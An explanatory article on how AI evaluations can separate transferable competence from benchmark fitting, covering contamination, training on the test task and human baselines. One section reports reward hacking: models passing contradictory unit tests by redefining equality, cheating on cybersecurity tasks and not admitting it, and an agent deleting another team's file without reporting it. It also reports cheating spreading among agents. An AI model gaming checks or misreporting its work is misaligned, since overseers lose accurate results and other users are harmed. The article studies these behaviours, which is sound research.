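# Can tests tell context-sensitive competence from task-specific optimisation in AI systems?

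## The question and the ideas it rests on

Evaluation is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that tries to establish what AI systems can do. Most of it relies on standard tests, and researchers often compare a system's score with that of a group of people. When the scores match, there are at least two possible explanations. The system may have an ability that carries over to new situations, which is what people usually infer from one another's exam results, or its training may have fitted it to that kind of test and little else. Several research groups have tried to tell these apart by changing the situation between training and testing, ideally in ways that neither the system nor its developers can predict.

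One example is ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles covering 16 simple concepts, such as "above and below". Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and then a new grid that the solver must transform in the same way. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compares several AI models' results on these puzzles with those of people from an online panel. OpenAI's model o3, which received the grids as tables of numbers and could run code, produced the right grid on 75.6% of the puzzles at the first try. The people, who saw pictures, got 73% right.

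o3 scored about as well as these people on abstract reasoning, but the researchers also had the rule behind each answer. About 27% of o3's right answers, compared with about 7% of people's, came with a rule that missed the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind or did not fit the examples. In one puzzle, the input is a row of colours and the answer is the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 got it right with a rule that takes the numbers standing for the colours, keeps those that occur least often, sorts them and returns the second smallest. For a made-up row coded 2, 5, 8, both rules give 5. If the row is recoloured to 5, 2, 8, the middle is 2, but Claude's rule still gives 5.

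A model may not have used its stated rule to reach the answer, though rule and grid agreed in over 90% of the cases the team checked. The human figure is less certain, because the team could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's right answers. If all of those were shortcuts, the human share would rise to roughly 26%, almost the same as o3's. People also never saw the number tables that made Claude's shortcut possible. There is probably a real difference behind the equal scores, but its size is uncertain.

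### The vocabulary of testing

ConceptARC is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with an agreed way of scoring the answers. The problems are a sample of something larger that the test's users care about. Fodor (2025) points out in *Line Goes Up?* that a high score therefore means little unless there is reason to think it predicts performance on related tasks outside the benchmark. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test gives evidence about what it is meant to measure. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues give the example of fast sudoku solving, which has poor construct validity as a measure of intelligence. They led a review of more than 400 AI benchmarks and found that about half of the papers did not clearly define what the benchmark was meant to measure, which makes it hard even to ask whether the measured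 ability carries over to other tasks.

The training distribution is the range of examples and situations that a system learned from, with their relative frequencies. For a program that tells cats from dogs, it might consist of daylight photographs, mostly of pets indoors. In a held-out test, the developers set some of those photographs aside before training and test the program on them later. A good result shows that the program did more than memorise, but it doesn't show how the program would do on pencil sketches or thermal images. Those are out-of-distribution, meaning that they differ in kind from the training examples. For a long time, game-playing research did not test systems out of distribution. According to *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), most of its test tasks were identical or extremely similar to the training tasks, and the resulting systems achieved superhuman scores on specific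 problems but could not generalise.

A model also needs software, called a harness, to supply its prompts, memory and tools. The harness can matter as much as the model. At the same reasoning effort setting, o3 solved 5.6% of the ConceptARC puzzles presented as pictures when it couldn't run code and 29.2% when it could. Strictly speaking, a score therefore measures the model and harness together.

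A human baseline is the measured performance of a defined group of people on the same test. It depends on who those people were and why they took part. *H-ARC* (2024), which measured people on the puzzle collection that ConceptARC imitates, warns that its averages describe online workers paid at a given rate, and that a different sample or more time pressure could have changed them. A baseline also depends on the choice of questions. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions that people should find easy, individual raters answered 80.3% of the 315 candidate questions correctly. The figure was 90.8% on the 136 questions that passed quality checks, partly because the team had dropped every question that fewer than three of four raters could solve.

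### Competence and performance

Competence is what a system is able to do, and performance is what it did on a particular occasion. The distinction goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky in 1965. In 2020 Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons between humans and machines should respect it, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, offer a version that does not presuppose a human mind. In their version, performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

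Performance doesn't always reflect competence. A student can do well on a test by cheating, or know the material but panic and do badly. Millière and Rathkopf's example of a machine that performs well without competence is a system that does addition by looking up answers in a giant table of memorised sums. It can score perfectly on sums in the table but has no way to work out any others.

Low scores can be misleading too. When o3 worked from pictures, only 29.2% of its grids were right, yet 40% of its rules captured the intended concept. The models often recognised the transformation but failed to carry it out, partly because they had trouble reading the grid's size from an image. The form of the question can also lower scores. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment by Hu and Frank on whether language models distinguish the grammatical "every child has studied" from the ungrammatical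 "every child have studied". Asking a model which sentence was better often gave worse results than comparing the probabilities it assigned to them. Giving an explicit verdict is an extra demand, separate from the sensitivity to grammar that the researchers wanted to measure.

A single success is also weak evidence of an ability in the ordinary sense. In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) require success to be reliable, not coincidental, and sustained across a range of conditions. Even very high scores on single tries do not fully establish this. The five best models on Humanity's First Exam answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues wrote the questions in families of four close variants and also computed how often a model would get all four right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The average for the same five models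 was 85.8%. Some drop was inevitable under so strict a rule. A person who slipped at random on 9.2% of questions, the human error rate on this test, would get 16 in a row right only about one time in five. The result shows that single-try scores overstate how dependable these models are, but it doesn't show that people are more dependable, because nobody tested people on the variants.

### Two explanations of a high score

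If the high score is not a fluke, one explanation is context-sensitive competence, an ability that keeps working when the task, the surroundings or the other people and agents involved change, because the system adjusts to those changes. Meertens and colleagues similarly describe context-sensitive processing as registering and responding to changes in the environment, in the system itself and in other agents. The rival explanation is task-specific optimisation, meaning improvement on one test or family of tests that does not carry over to other tasks calling for the same ability. This happens to people too. Fodor notes that coaching for an IQ test raises a person's score but makes it a worse predictor of how they will do on anything else.

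These are the ends of a range, and most real systems fall somewhere between them. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, marks out several stretches of it. Local generalisation is success on new examples from a known source, such as fresh photographs of cats and dogs. Broad generalisation covers a whole field of activity, including situations that the system's makers could not have foreseen; a household robot that can walk into a strange kitchen and make coffee would have it. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with anything the system has met. It is therefore more useful to ask how far an ability reaches than whether a system "really" has it. (Some writers doubt that the distinction holds up at all, since any collection of tasks, however varied, *Extended Intelligence* (2022) argues, itself defines one specific task.)

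A system's place on the range also doesn't depend on how closely it resembles people. Millière and Rathkopf object to treating any difference from the human method as a sign that competence is missing. A network that adds by a general procedure no human uses is still competent at addition. The same reasoning applies to the ConceptARC rules. Claude's "second smallest number" rule is flawed because it fails when the colours change. A strange rule that still worked after every such change would not be evidence against the model.

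### The proposal

That example already contains the idea of the test. The proposal is to change three things between training and testing:

- The task, meaning what the system has to achieve. A chess program might learn that the object is now to capture all of the opponent's pawns, with checkmate no longer counting.
- The environment: what the system observes, what actions it has, and how the world responds. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) gives a strict definition for AI agents that carry out jobs on a computer. The goal and the criterion of success stay as they were, but something in the files, tools or permissions no longer fits an assumption behind a strategy that used to work, and the agent has to discover this for itself. If the old behaviour still succeeds, the change was a weak test.
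- The social context, meaning the other people or agents that the system must deal with and the conventions they follow. Who they are makes a great difference. Doing well in the company of bacteria or sea sponges, as *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (2012) remarks, has little to do with social intelligence as people know it.

Neither the system nor its developers should be able to predict the changes, and people should take the test under the same changes.

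Both explanations predict a high score on the original test, so more questions of the same kind cannot decide between them. Their predictions differ when a change affects something that a fitted solution depends on but the ability does not. A competent system adjusts to the change, while a fitted one carries on as before and fails. However, if developers know what change is coming, they can train for it, and either explanation could again account for a high score. The changes therefore have to be unforeseen by the developers as well as the system, a condition that Chollet builds into the term "developer-aware generalisation".

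Researchers compare the system with people because a fall in its score may only mean that the change made the test harder for anyone. If people keep most of their score and the system loses most of its own, general difficulty is a poor explanation. In related advice, Bean and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers vary things that barely trouble people but often trouble models, such as the number of digits in a sum or an unimportant detail in the wording.

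The argument is better at supporting competence than at ruling it out. If a system keeps succeeding through a series of changes that its developers did not foresee, its success is hard to explain by task-specific optimisation. But a system that fails may either lack the ability or have trouble with something incidental, as o3 did with the pictures, and people's success on the same tasks does not show which explanation is right.

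### Where the proposal comes from

The proposal in this form seems to have come from several lines of work rather than a single text. Most of them started from discomfort with programs that were superhuman at one game. Chollet explains why those programs were less informative than they looked. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, so their skill is evidence of a general capacity to learn. Chollet argues that a program's developers, however, can produce as much skill as they like by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge, so the score reflects their effort more than anything the program could do elsewhere. Chollet therefore proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the puzzle collection from which ConceptARC descends.

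Parts of the idea are older. *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (2016) observed that the task, the environment and the agent itself may each change, and predicted that "specialists on the test" would undermine any standard set of tests. The nearest thing to a founding document is *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), in which DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a new programme. The announcement began with chess and Go programs stronger than any human player. The programme manager, Ted Senator, asked what such a program would do if the board grew or rooks began to move like bishops mid-game.

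The call for proposals that followed, DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), said that AI research relied on training data in which environment, goals and context never changed, and that researchers who did test for novelty often invented the novelty themselves. It defined novelty as a situation that violates assumptions about agents, the environment or their interactions. Some teams would generate the changes and others would build the systems that had to cope with them, and the call asked for changes "not easily predictable" by those systems or their researchers. The programme started in November 2019 and was due to end in 2023, according to USC Viterbi's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty?* (2020), which describes one team's plan to teach an AI Monopoly and then discard the rules.

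SAIL-ON's list of possible changes led to a test that included people. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) used a version of the video game Angry Birds, in which the player destroys pigs by shooting birds from a slingshot. Each program played a varying number of ordinary levels, from 1 to 40, and then 40 levels in which something was different. The 47 human volunteers played a few ordinary levels and four changed ones. When gravity pointed upwards, people passed 92% of the last levels they played, and no program passed more than 3%. This gap is weaker evidence about learning than it seems, because the programs that adapted best aimed with a ready-made trajectory calculator that assumed normal gravity. They did far better when the change left the calculator usable. When some objects became magnetic, two of them ended slightly ahead of the people, though they had had ten times as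 many levels to adjust. All the programs were small and much weaker than current models. The test also left out one of the three changes, a change to the player's own goal. The variation labelled "goals" changes only the goal of another agent in the game, a patch of turbulent air.

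## How a score can rise without the ability it is taken to show

Training can raise a benchmark score in ways that have little to do with the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The training data may contain the test questions or equivalent ones. Developers may know what kind of test is coming and prepare their model for it. An AI agent may pass an automated check without completing the task. Most of this does not require bad faith, and some of it happens without the developers' knowledge.

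### Exact copies of test questions

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close equivalents, in the training data. It was easier to avoid when the designer of a test also supplied the training examples. Today one organisation usually writes the test and another gathers the training data, much of it from the web. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes how test items get into that data. Many test sets are on public sites such as GitHub, where the programs that collect training data can pick them up. Others draw on text that was already public; SQuAD, a reading test, uses passages from Wikipedia. Testing a commercial model also sends the questions to its developer, who may store them and train later models on them.

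The effect can be large. In 2023 OpenAI reported strong results for its model GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and said there was no contamination. Zhang and colleagues recount that a later check found GPT-4 solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of a set of more recent ones. Ten problems are a small sample, and the recent ones may have been harder, but a real ability to program is unlikely to depend on when a problem was published.

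Outsiders can seldom settle such cases. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the main language models of 30 developers as of September 2024 and found enough information to judge the overlap between training and test data for only nine. Researchers can also look for memorisation without seeing the training data, for example by giving a model the opening of a test question and checking whether it completes the rest word for word. But a developer can train a model not to reproduce what it has memorised, so finding no sign of memorisation doesn't prove much.

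Olmo 3, a family of language models from the research institute AI2, is one of the few whose training data anyone can inspect. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found that this data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported scores. (The team has since fixed the error.) The copies were in the data for the last stage of training, during which the model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9%. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused this rise. They found no copies in the data for an earlier stage, which produced a larger rise, from 18% to 28.4%, and they attribute that rise to better logical reasoning. A contaminated score can therefore also reflect some real progress.

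### Reworded questions

Developers usually look for contamination by matching text. They might remove any training passage that shares thirteen consecutive words with a test item. This misses questions with the same content in different words. Spiesberger and colleagues call these semantic duplicates and define them as having the same underlying logic or method as a test item, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. One problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises for beginners, asks for a function that takes a list containing other lists and returns all the elements in a single list. Olmo 3's training data contains a program that does this by a different method and with different variable names.

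To see how common such duplicates are, the team searched about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training data, made up of all its fine-tuning data (the examples for the later, shorter rounds of training) and a random 1% of the much larger body of text used earlier. A separate model converted every passage and test problem into a long list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. For each problem, the team took the 100 closest passages from each dataset, and another language model judged whether they were true duplicates. A stronger model then rechecked the passages judged to be duplicates.

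Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate in the training text, and so did 76% of the problems in a Codeforces test set. There were probably more duplicates than the team found, because the search covered little of the early training text and the judging model missed some duplicates that people had identified by hand. None of the usual filters the team tried, including those that OpenAI, Anthropic and AI2 have described for their own models, removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

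The 100% figure is less worrying than it sounds, because any large collection of code will contain many programs that merge lists, and a human programmer will have met the same exercises. Duplicates were also more common for easier Codeforces problems, so a model could do better on duplicated problems simply because they are easier. The team therefore had to add duplicates on purpose to find out whether they raise scores.

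### What a model learns from duplicates

The clearest results come from 250 murder mysteries in a benchmark called MuSR. Each is a long story generated from a logic tree of facts about two suspects' means, motive and opportunity, and the solver has to name the murderer. The mysteries suited the experiment because the team had found nothing like them in the Olmo data it searched. The version of Olmo 3 tested, a small model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), got 66% of them right, compared with about 50% for guessing.

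Spiesberger and colleagues split the mysteries into two halves of 125 and made duplicates of only one half. Some duplicates told a new story from the same logic tree. Others also changed one or more facts in the tree without affecting the answer. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, wrote worked solutions, and the team fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the duplicates and solutions. They then tested it on the original mysteries from both halves and on TrueDetective, a different benchmark of detective puzzles. In separate runs, they used exact copies instead of the duplicates.

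They repeated the procedure with ZebraLogic and MBPP. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, or a range of percentages if they made several kinds of duplicates.

| Fine-tuning data | Half with copies or duplicates in training | Held-out half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR** | | | TrueDetective |
| None | 66.0 (all items) | 66.0 (all items) | 28.3 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
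| Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| **ZebraLogic** | | | ARC-Challenge |
| None | 36.9 (all items) | 36.9 (all items) | 50.1 |
| Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| Semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 49.3–50.7 |
| **MBPP** | | | HumanEval |
| None | 46.4 (all items) | 46.4 (all items) | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

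After the model trained on copies or duplicates of half the MuSR mysteries, its accuracy rose to about 87% on both that half and the held-out half. If it had only memorised answers, it would have done better on the first half, so it had learned something that works for all mysteries constructed this way. Training on passages that were close to MuSR in topic, but not duplicates, made almost no difference, so the gain doesn't come from reading more about crime. The model's score on TrueDetective, a related benchmark, did not change. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalisation" for gains that extend to held-out items from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

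TrueDetective is the weak point in this evidence because it might be too hard to show a modest improvement in detective reasoning. Random guessing gets about 24% on it, and Olmo 3 started close to that, at 28%. Some of the MuSR gain may also come from the worked solutions, because solutions from a better teacher model produced larger gains.

The other two benchmarks don't fit the pattern neatly. ZebraLogic consists of grid puzzles in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out which features belong together. Exact copies raised the score on both halves, but semantic duplicates barely helped, and one combination of changes (shuffling the clues, replacing the categories and rewording the text) lowered it by almost nine points. The team suspects that so many changes at once made the puzzles, and Claude's solutions to them, too different from the originals. The experiment is hard to interpret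 anyway, because Olmo 3 had already trained on copies of about half of the puzzles, so many of the "held-out" ones were not new to it. ARC-Challenge, the related benchmark, consists of school science questions (not Chollet's ARC puzzles), and there is little reason to expect practice with logic grids to help with those.

On MBPP, exact copies raised the score mostly on exercises the model had seen, which looks like ordinary memorising. Duplicates raised it by a similar amount on the seen and unseen halves, and also raised the score on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%. Each figure has a standard error of almost four points, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger. If the gain is real, the model may have become better at programming. Claude had written several solutions to each exercise, with instructions to make each structurally different from the last, and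 students often learn more than the answer when they solve a problem in several ways.

In a more realistic experiment than training only on duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 with MuSR duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries. They compared models trained on this contaminated set with clean versions trained on the original 10,000. On the held-out mysteries, the contaminated version finished ahead by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 11.4 for its successor, Qwen3.5. Part of Olmo 3's lead arose because the clean version got worse during training. The dose of four duplicates per mystery in 10,000 examples was estimated from MBPP, where duplicates are everywhere, while the Olmo data seems to contain none for MuSR. The experiment therefore shows how much such a dose can affect a held-out score, but it isn't evidence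 that any published MuSR score is inflated.

### Training on the test task

Developers can also prepare a model for a kind of test without using any of its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. Some developers mix question-and-answer exercises into pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Others try several mixtures of training data and keep one that leads to good benchmark results. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard this as malpractice, but they suspected it explained much of the apparent progress of language models.

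They compared 56 base models, which are models as they come out of pretraining, before developers tune them to follow instructions. The dividing line was November 2023, because technical reports began to mention such practices at about that time. One of the two main benchmarks was MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions that tests knowledge of the world. The other was GSM8K, which consists of mathematical problems that take several steps. Newer models might do better simply because more computation went into them, so the team fitted an equation that takes computation into account:

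A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

- A is the model's accuracy on the benchmark.
- C is the amount of computation in pretraining. The team estimated it as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text.
- c is a threshold on the scale of log C. Below it, max(0, log C − c) is zero, and extra computation makes no difference.
- α is the slope above the threshold, or how much accuracy rises with each further unit of log C.
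- N is 1 for a model from after November 2023 and 0 for an older one.
- θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same computation.
- r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% on MMLU because each question has four options.

Newer models scored an estimated 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, on average, than older models trained with the same amount of computation (θ = 0.073 and 0.191). The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice material, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. Afterwards both leads were half a point, too small to distinguish from zero. The older models had improved greatly and the newer ones much less, as one would expect if the newer ones had already had similar practice.

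Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also reproduced the gap by fine-tuning some of the older models on the practice material. The fine-tuned models scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than the same models before fine-tuning. These gains were slightly larger than the newer models' leads over the older ones.

Newer models' lead on MMLU is unlikely to come from memorised test questions, because an experiment found that it depends on the format of the questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag (a test of common sense), researchers normally don't show the model a list of options. They calculate how probable the model finds each possible answer as a continuation of the question, and count the most probable as its choice. Newer models had almost no lead in this format. When the team rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, with all the options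 shown, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Their lead on MMLU almost disappeared when the team dropped the multiple-choice format. A lead that came from memorising the questions or knowing more about the subjects should have survived the change, so newer models seem to have been mainly better at multiple choice.

This experiment doesn't explain the newer models' lead on GSM8K. The six hundred thousand maths problems may well have taught the older models some mathematics. In that case, the newer models' lead reflected a real skill, but one that any of the models could acquire with the same practice. The results also don't mean that models had stopped improving, because θ compares models with equal computation, and models with more computation still scored higher after the fine-tuning.

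Lack of practice can also hide what a model knows. Before fine-tuning, the older models did no better than chance on MMLU until pretraining reached about 10²² arithmetic operations. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice examples, that threshold fell to less than a twentieth of its earlier level. The smaller models had apparently picked up some of the relevant knowledge but couldn't use it in the test's format without practice.

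The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 70 billion parameters, so the exact leads apply to a past generation of models. The best evidence since then is probably the MuSR runs on Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, where a little targeted material still changed held-out scores by about ten points. But those runs used small models and duplicates of particular questions, so they don't show how much of a current leading model's score comes from practice with the format.

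### Why a held-out test can't decide

Suppose an evaluator who doesn't know how the fine-tuned Olmo 3 was trained tests it on the half of the MuSR mysteries that had no duplicates in its training data. The model gets about 87% of them right. The evaluator can correctly conclude that it hasn't just memorised answers. The TrueDetective result gives no support for the broader conclusion that the model is good at working out who committed a crime, though the evaluator might naturally draw it too.

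A held-out test from the same source as the training items can reveal memorisation, but it can't distinguish a model fitted to the whole family of questions from one with the wider ability. In one case, training on exact copies of MBPP exercises led to a score of 63% on one half of the exercises and 49% on the held-out half.

Spiesberger and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a second benchmark from the same field on which the model scores well above chance. If only the first score rises, shallow generalisation is the likely reason. If both rise, as happened with MBPP and HumanEval, the case for a wider ability is stronger, unless the developers prepared the model for both.

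Some researchers see nothing wrong with such preparation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare it to training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, but the organisers did not forbid such training, and it became a normal way to prepare. Students who practise on past exam papers are not considered cheats either. Spiesberger and colleagues also take seriously the practical argument that developers may not need models that can handle unfamiliar kinds of task if they can include every common task in the training data.

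This is a good defence of the practice. A company that wants a model to write short Python functions loses nothing if the model has practised on thousands of them. It is a weaker defence of the usual reading of a test score as evidence of a much broader ability. Spiesberger and colleagues reply that developers who pursue this strategy should say so, and that filling in the gaps between familiar examples may not be the same as handling a new kind of situation. The comparison with students is also limited, because no student can work through hundreds of thousands of practice questions, so one who does well has usually had to learn some of the subject. Examiners also know roughly how much practice a candidate can have had, whereas evaluators of AI systems often have no idea.

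### Passing the check without doing the task

A program usually scores an agent's work. In software engineering, this program often consists of unit tests, which check that a piece of code gives the right output for certain inputs. An agent can sometimes pass these tests without solving the underlying problem, which researchers call reward hacking. Reiter points out in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* that training a system to maximise a score rewards cheating as readily as a useful solution, so the system will cheat if that scores best.

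ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark that Reiter describes, makes cheating easy to recognise by using unit tests that contradict each other. For instance, the tests may require the same function to return both 4 and 5 for the input 2. A model can pass them only by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated most often of the models tested, in 76% of cases. One method was to redefine equality so that every comparison returned true.

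Agents with web access can also look up the answers during the test, even if their training data predates it. Reiter cites a study by Han and colleagues in which some models' scores on question-answering benchmarks fell by 15% when the researchers blocked one website that hosted some of the test data.

How much cheating inflates scores depends on the test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited the records of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. A model that cheated might have passed honestly if it had tried, so the honest success rate probably lies between the two figures. Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating considerably but did not stop it.

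Asking models afterwards whether they cheated doesn't work well. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. Some models may have misunderstood the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates of about 9% to 14% for four of the models, over 475 runs each. AISI defined cheating broadly, to cover any shortcut to the goal that the rules banned or that fell outside the task's scope.

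The AISI results don't support Reiter's suspicion that models cheat more as they become more capable. CyberScoop reports that the institute found no relation between capability and the tendency to cheat, and that its researchers think the cause lies in how developers train the models. Results from December 2026 fit the researchers' explanation better than Reiter's. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security company's safety tests, covers 20 models in 25 scenarios. One of the strongest models available cheated in under 1% of runs, while the worst cheated in more than 60%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The rates measure how readily each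 model takes a shortcut in Gray Swan's scenarios, not how far cheating has raised its published benchmark scores.

A model that rarely cheats when working alone may cheat more often alongside other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with more than 20,000 agents, based on six leading models, that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, which an agent might take as permission, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Vaid later gave agents a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no teammates' work. The shortcut carried over to the new task, so changing the task doesn't screen out this kind of false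 success if a similar checker does the scoring. Someone still has to read the record of what the agent did, as Kouremetis did for 1,518 runs.

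## What a human baseline adds, and when the comparison misleads

If people can still pass a changed test, it has a solution and its instructions make sense. If their scores fall too, the drop is a rough measure of how much the change should lower scores, and researchers can subtract it from the AI system's drop.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is an example of the second use. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, and a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program's code. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, agents write pull requests to fix real problems in open-source software, and automatic tests determine whether they have succeeded. METR kept the problems and the agents' solutions but replaced the tests with four maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into a project. They reviewed 296 AI solutions much as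 they would in their normal work.

METR asked project maintainers to review solutions written by AI agents. A high rejection rate could mean that the solutions were poor or that the maintainers were strict, so METR also gave them 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted in the past, without saying which solutions were human. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions. METR then divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the agents scored on average about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. Without it, the gap would have been about 35 points.

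The 68% measures how strictly the new check treats work that had already been accepted, so it can be used to correct for the change of judge. It doesn't measure how well people program, because all 47 solutions had already passed review once. Human developers can also usually improve their work in response to comments, whereas the agents had a single attempt, so METR doesn't conclude that agents are unable to write acceptable code.

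The two purposes need different baselines. A few successes are enough to show that a test is solvable, almost regardless of who achieved them. *H-ARC* suggests that whether any human could solve a puzzle is a more durable fact than the average score. To estimate how much a change should lower scores, researchers need the typical score of comparable people, tested in the same way before and after the change. The best person's score would be a poor guide because a change that defeats most people may barely affect an expert's score.

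### The choices behind a human score

Small details of a test can greatly change the human score. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 153 people on 960 questions about images from ten benchmarks. They saw each image either for 80 milliseconds, too short for most eye movements, or for as long as they liked. They read the question either before or after the image. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the main online study, where each question had two options, so guessing would score 50%.

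| | Question only after the image | Question before the image |
|---|---|---|
| Image shown for 80 ms | 66.9 | 68.7 |
| Image shown for as long as the person liked | 75.8 | 81.0 |

On one benchmark, people's scores differed by 24 points between the worst and best conditions. Of the 20 AI models tested on the same questions, 13 did better than people who had glimpsed the image and then read the question, but only six did better than people who had read the question first and taken their time. The models' answers were the same in both comparisons. The number of answer options also affected people's scores. On a subset of the questions, they scored 16 to 21 points lower when they chose from the original two to five options.

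Readers of a benchmark paper usually can't tell which conditions apply. Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of this kind and found no human baseline in 52. Another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. One paper stated a time limit and one gave the screen resolution. The studies may have been careful, as the team points out, but nobody can reproduce a baseline from such reports.

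V\*, a benchmark that involves finding small details in large images, shows how a human baseline can mislead. Its published human score is about 99%, but in the *HumanVQA* study people reached at most 61% on a sample of its questions, probably because the details were too small to make out on a fixed-size screen. A model that scored 80% would look clearly worse than people by the first figure and clearly better by the second. The published score is adequate for its original purpose, which was to show that the task is solvable. But treating it as the normal human score could be a case of what *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation", the bias of judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of what people can do.

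A human baseline also depends on how people are paid and how their failures are treated, as METR's work on "time horizons" illustrates. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. To measure those lengths, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected more than 800 attempts by people, totalling 2,529 hours. For most of the longer tasks they relied on outside contractors, who received bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. A contractor facing a hard task could often earn more by guessing or giving up and moving on. Although METR was willing to pay for up to eight hours per task, the people's own time horizon, measured in the same way as the models', was only about an hour and a half, which Kwa and colleagues consider artificially low.

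METR counted only successful attempts when it estimated how long a task takes people. This excludes people who gave up from boredom, but it also makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because people who were slow or got stuck are left out of the average. Time spent on instructions has the opposite effect. In a sample of recordings, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time on 5- to 15-minute tasks reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Contractors could also use AI tools on one set of tasks but not on another. According to a later note by METR (2026), the ordinary mean would have given times about 25% longer than the geometric mean it used, and top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would have been faster than its contractors.

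None of these choices is plainly wrong, but readers need to know about them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, calls for developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers should also report any differences between the people's test and the model's. If they have no human baseline, they should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the whole standard, not just the part on baselines. All three included some of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports.

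### When people disagree with the answer key

A new human baseline can also reveal faults in the official answers. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) took 30 items from each of nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, moral judgement and other people's beliefs. Each item had a single official answer. The researchers collected 2,685 responses, about ten per item, from 117 people, who rated each possible answer from 0 to 100. They then calculated how often these ratings agreed with the official answer.

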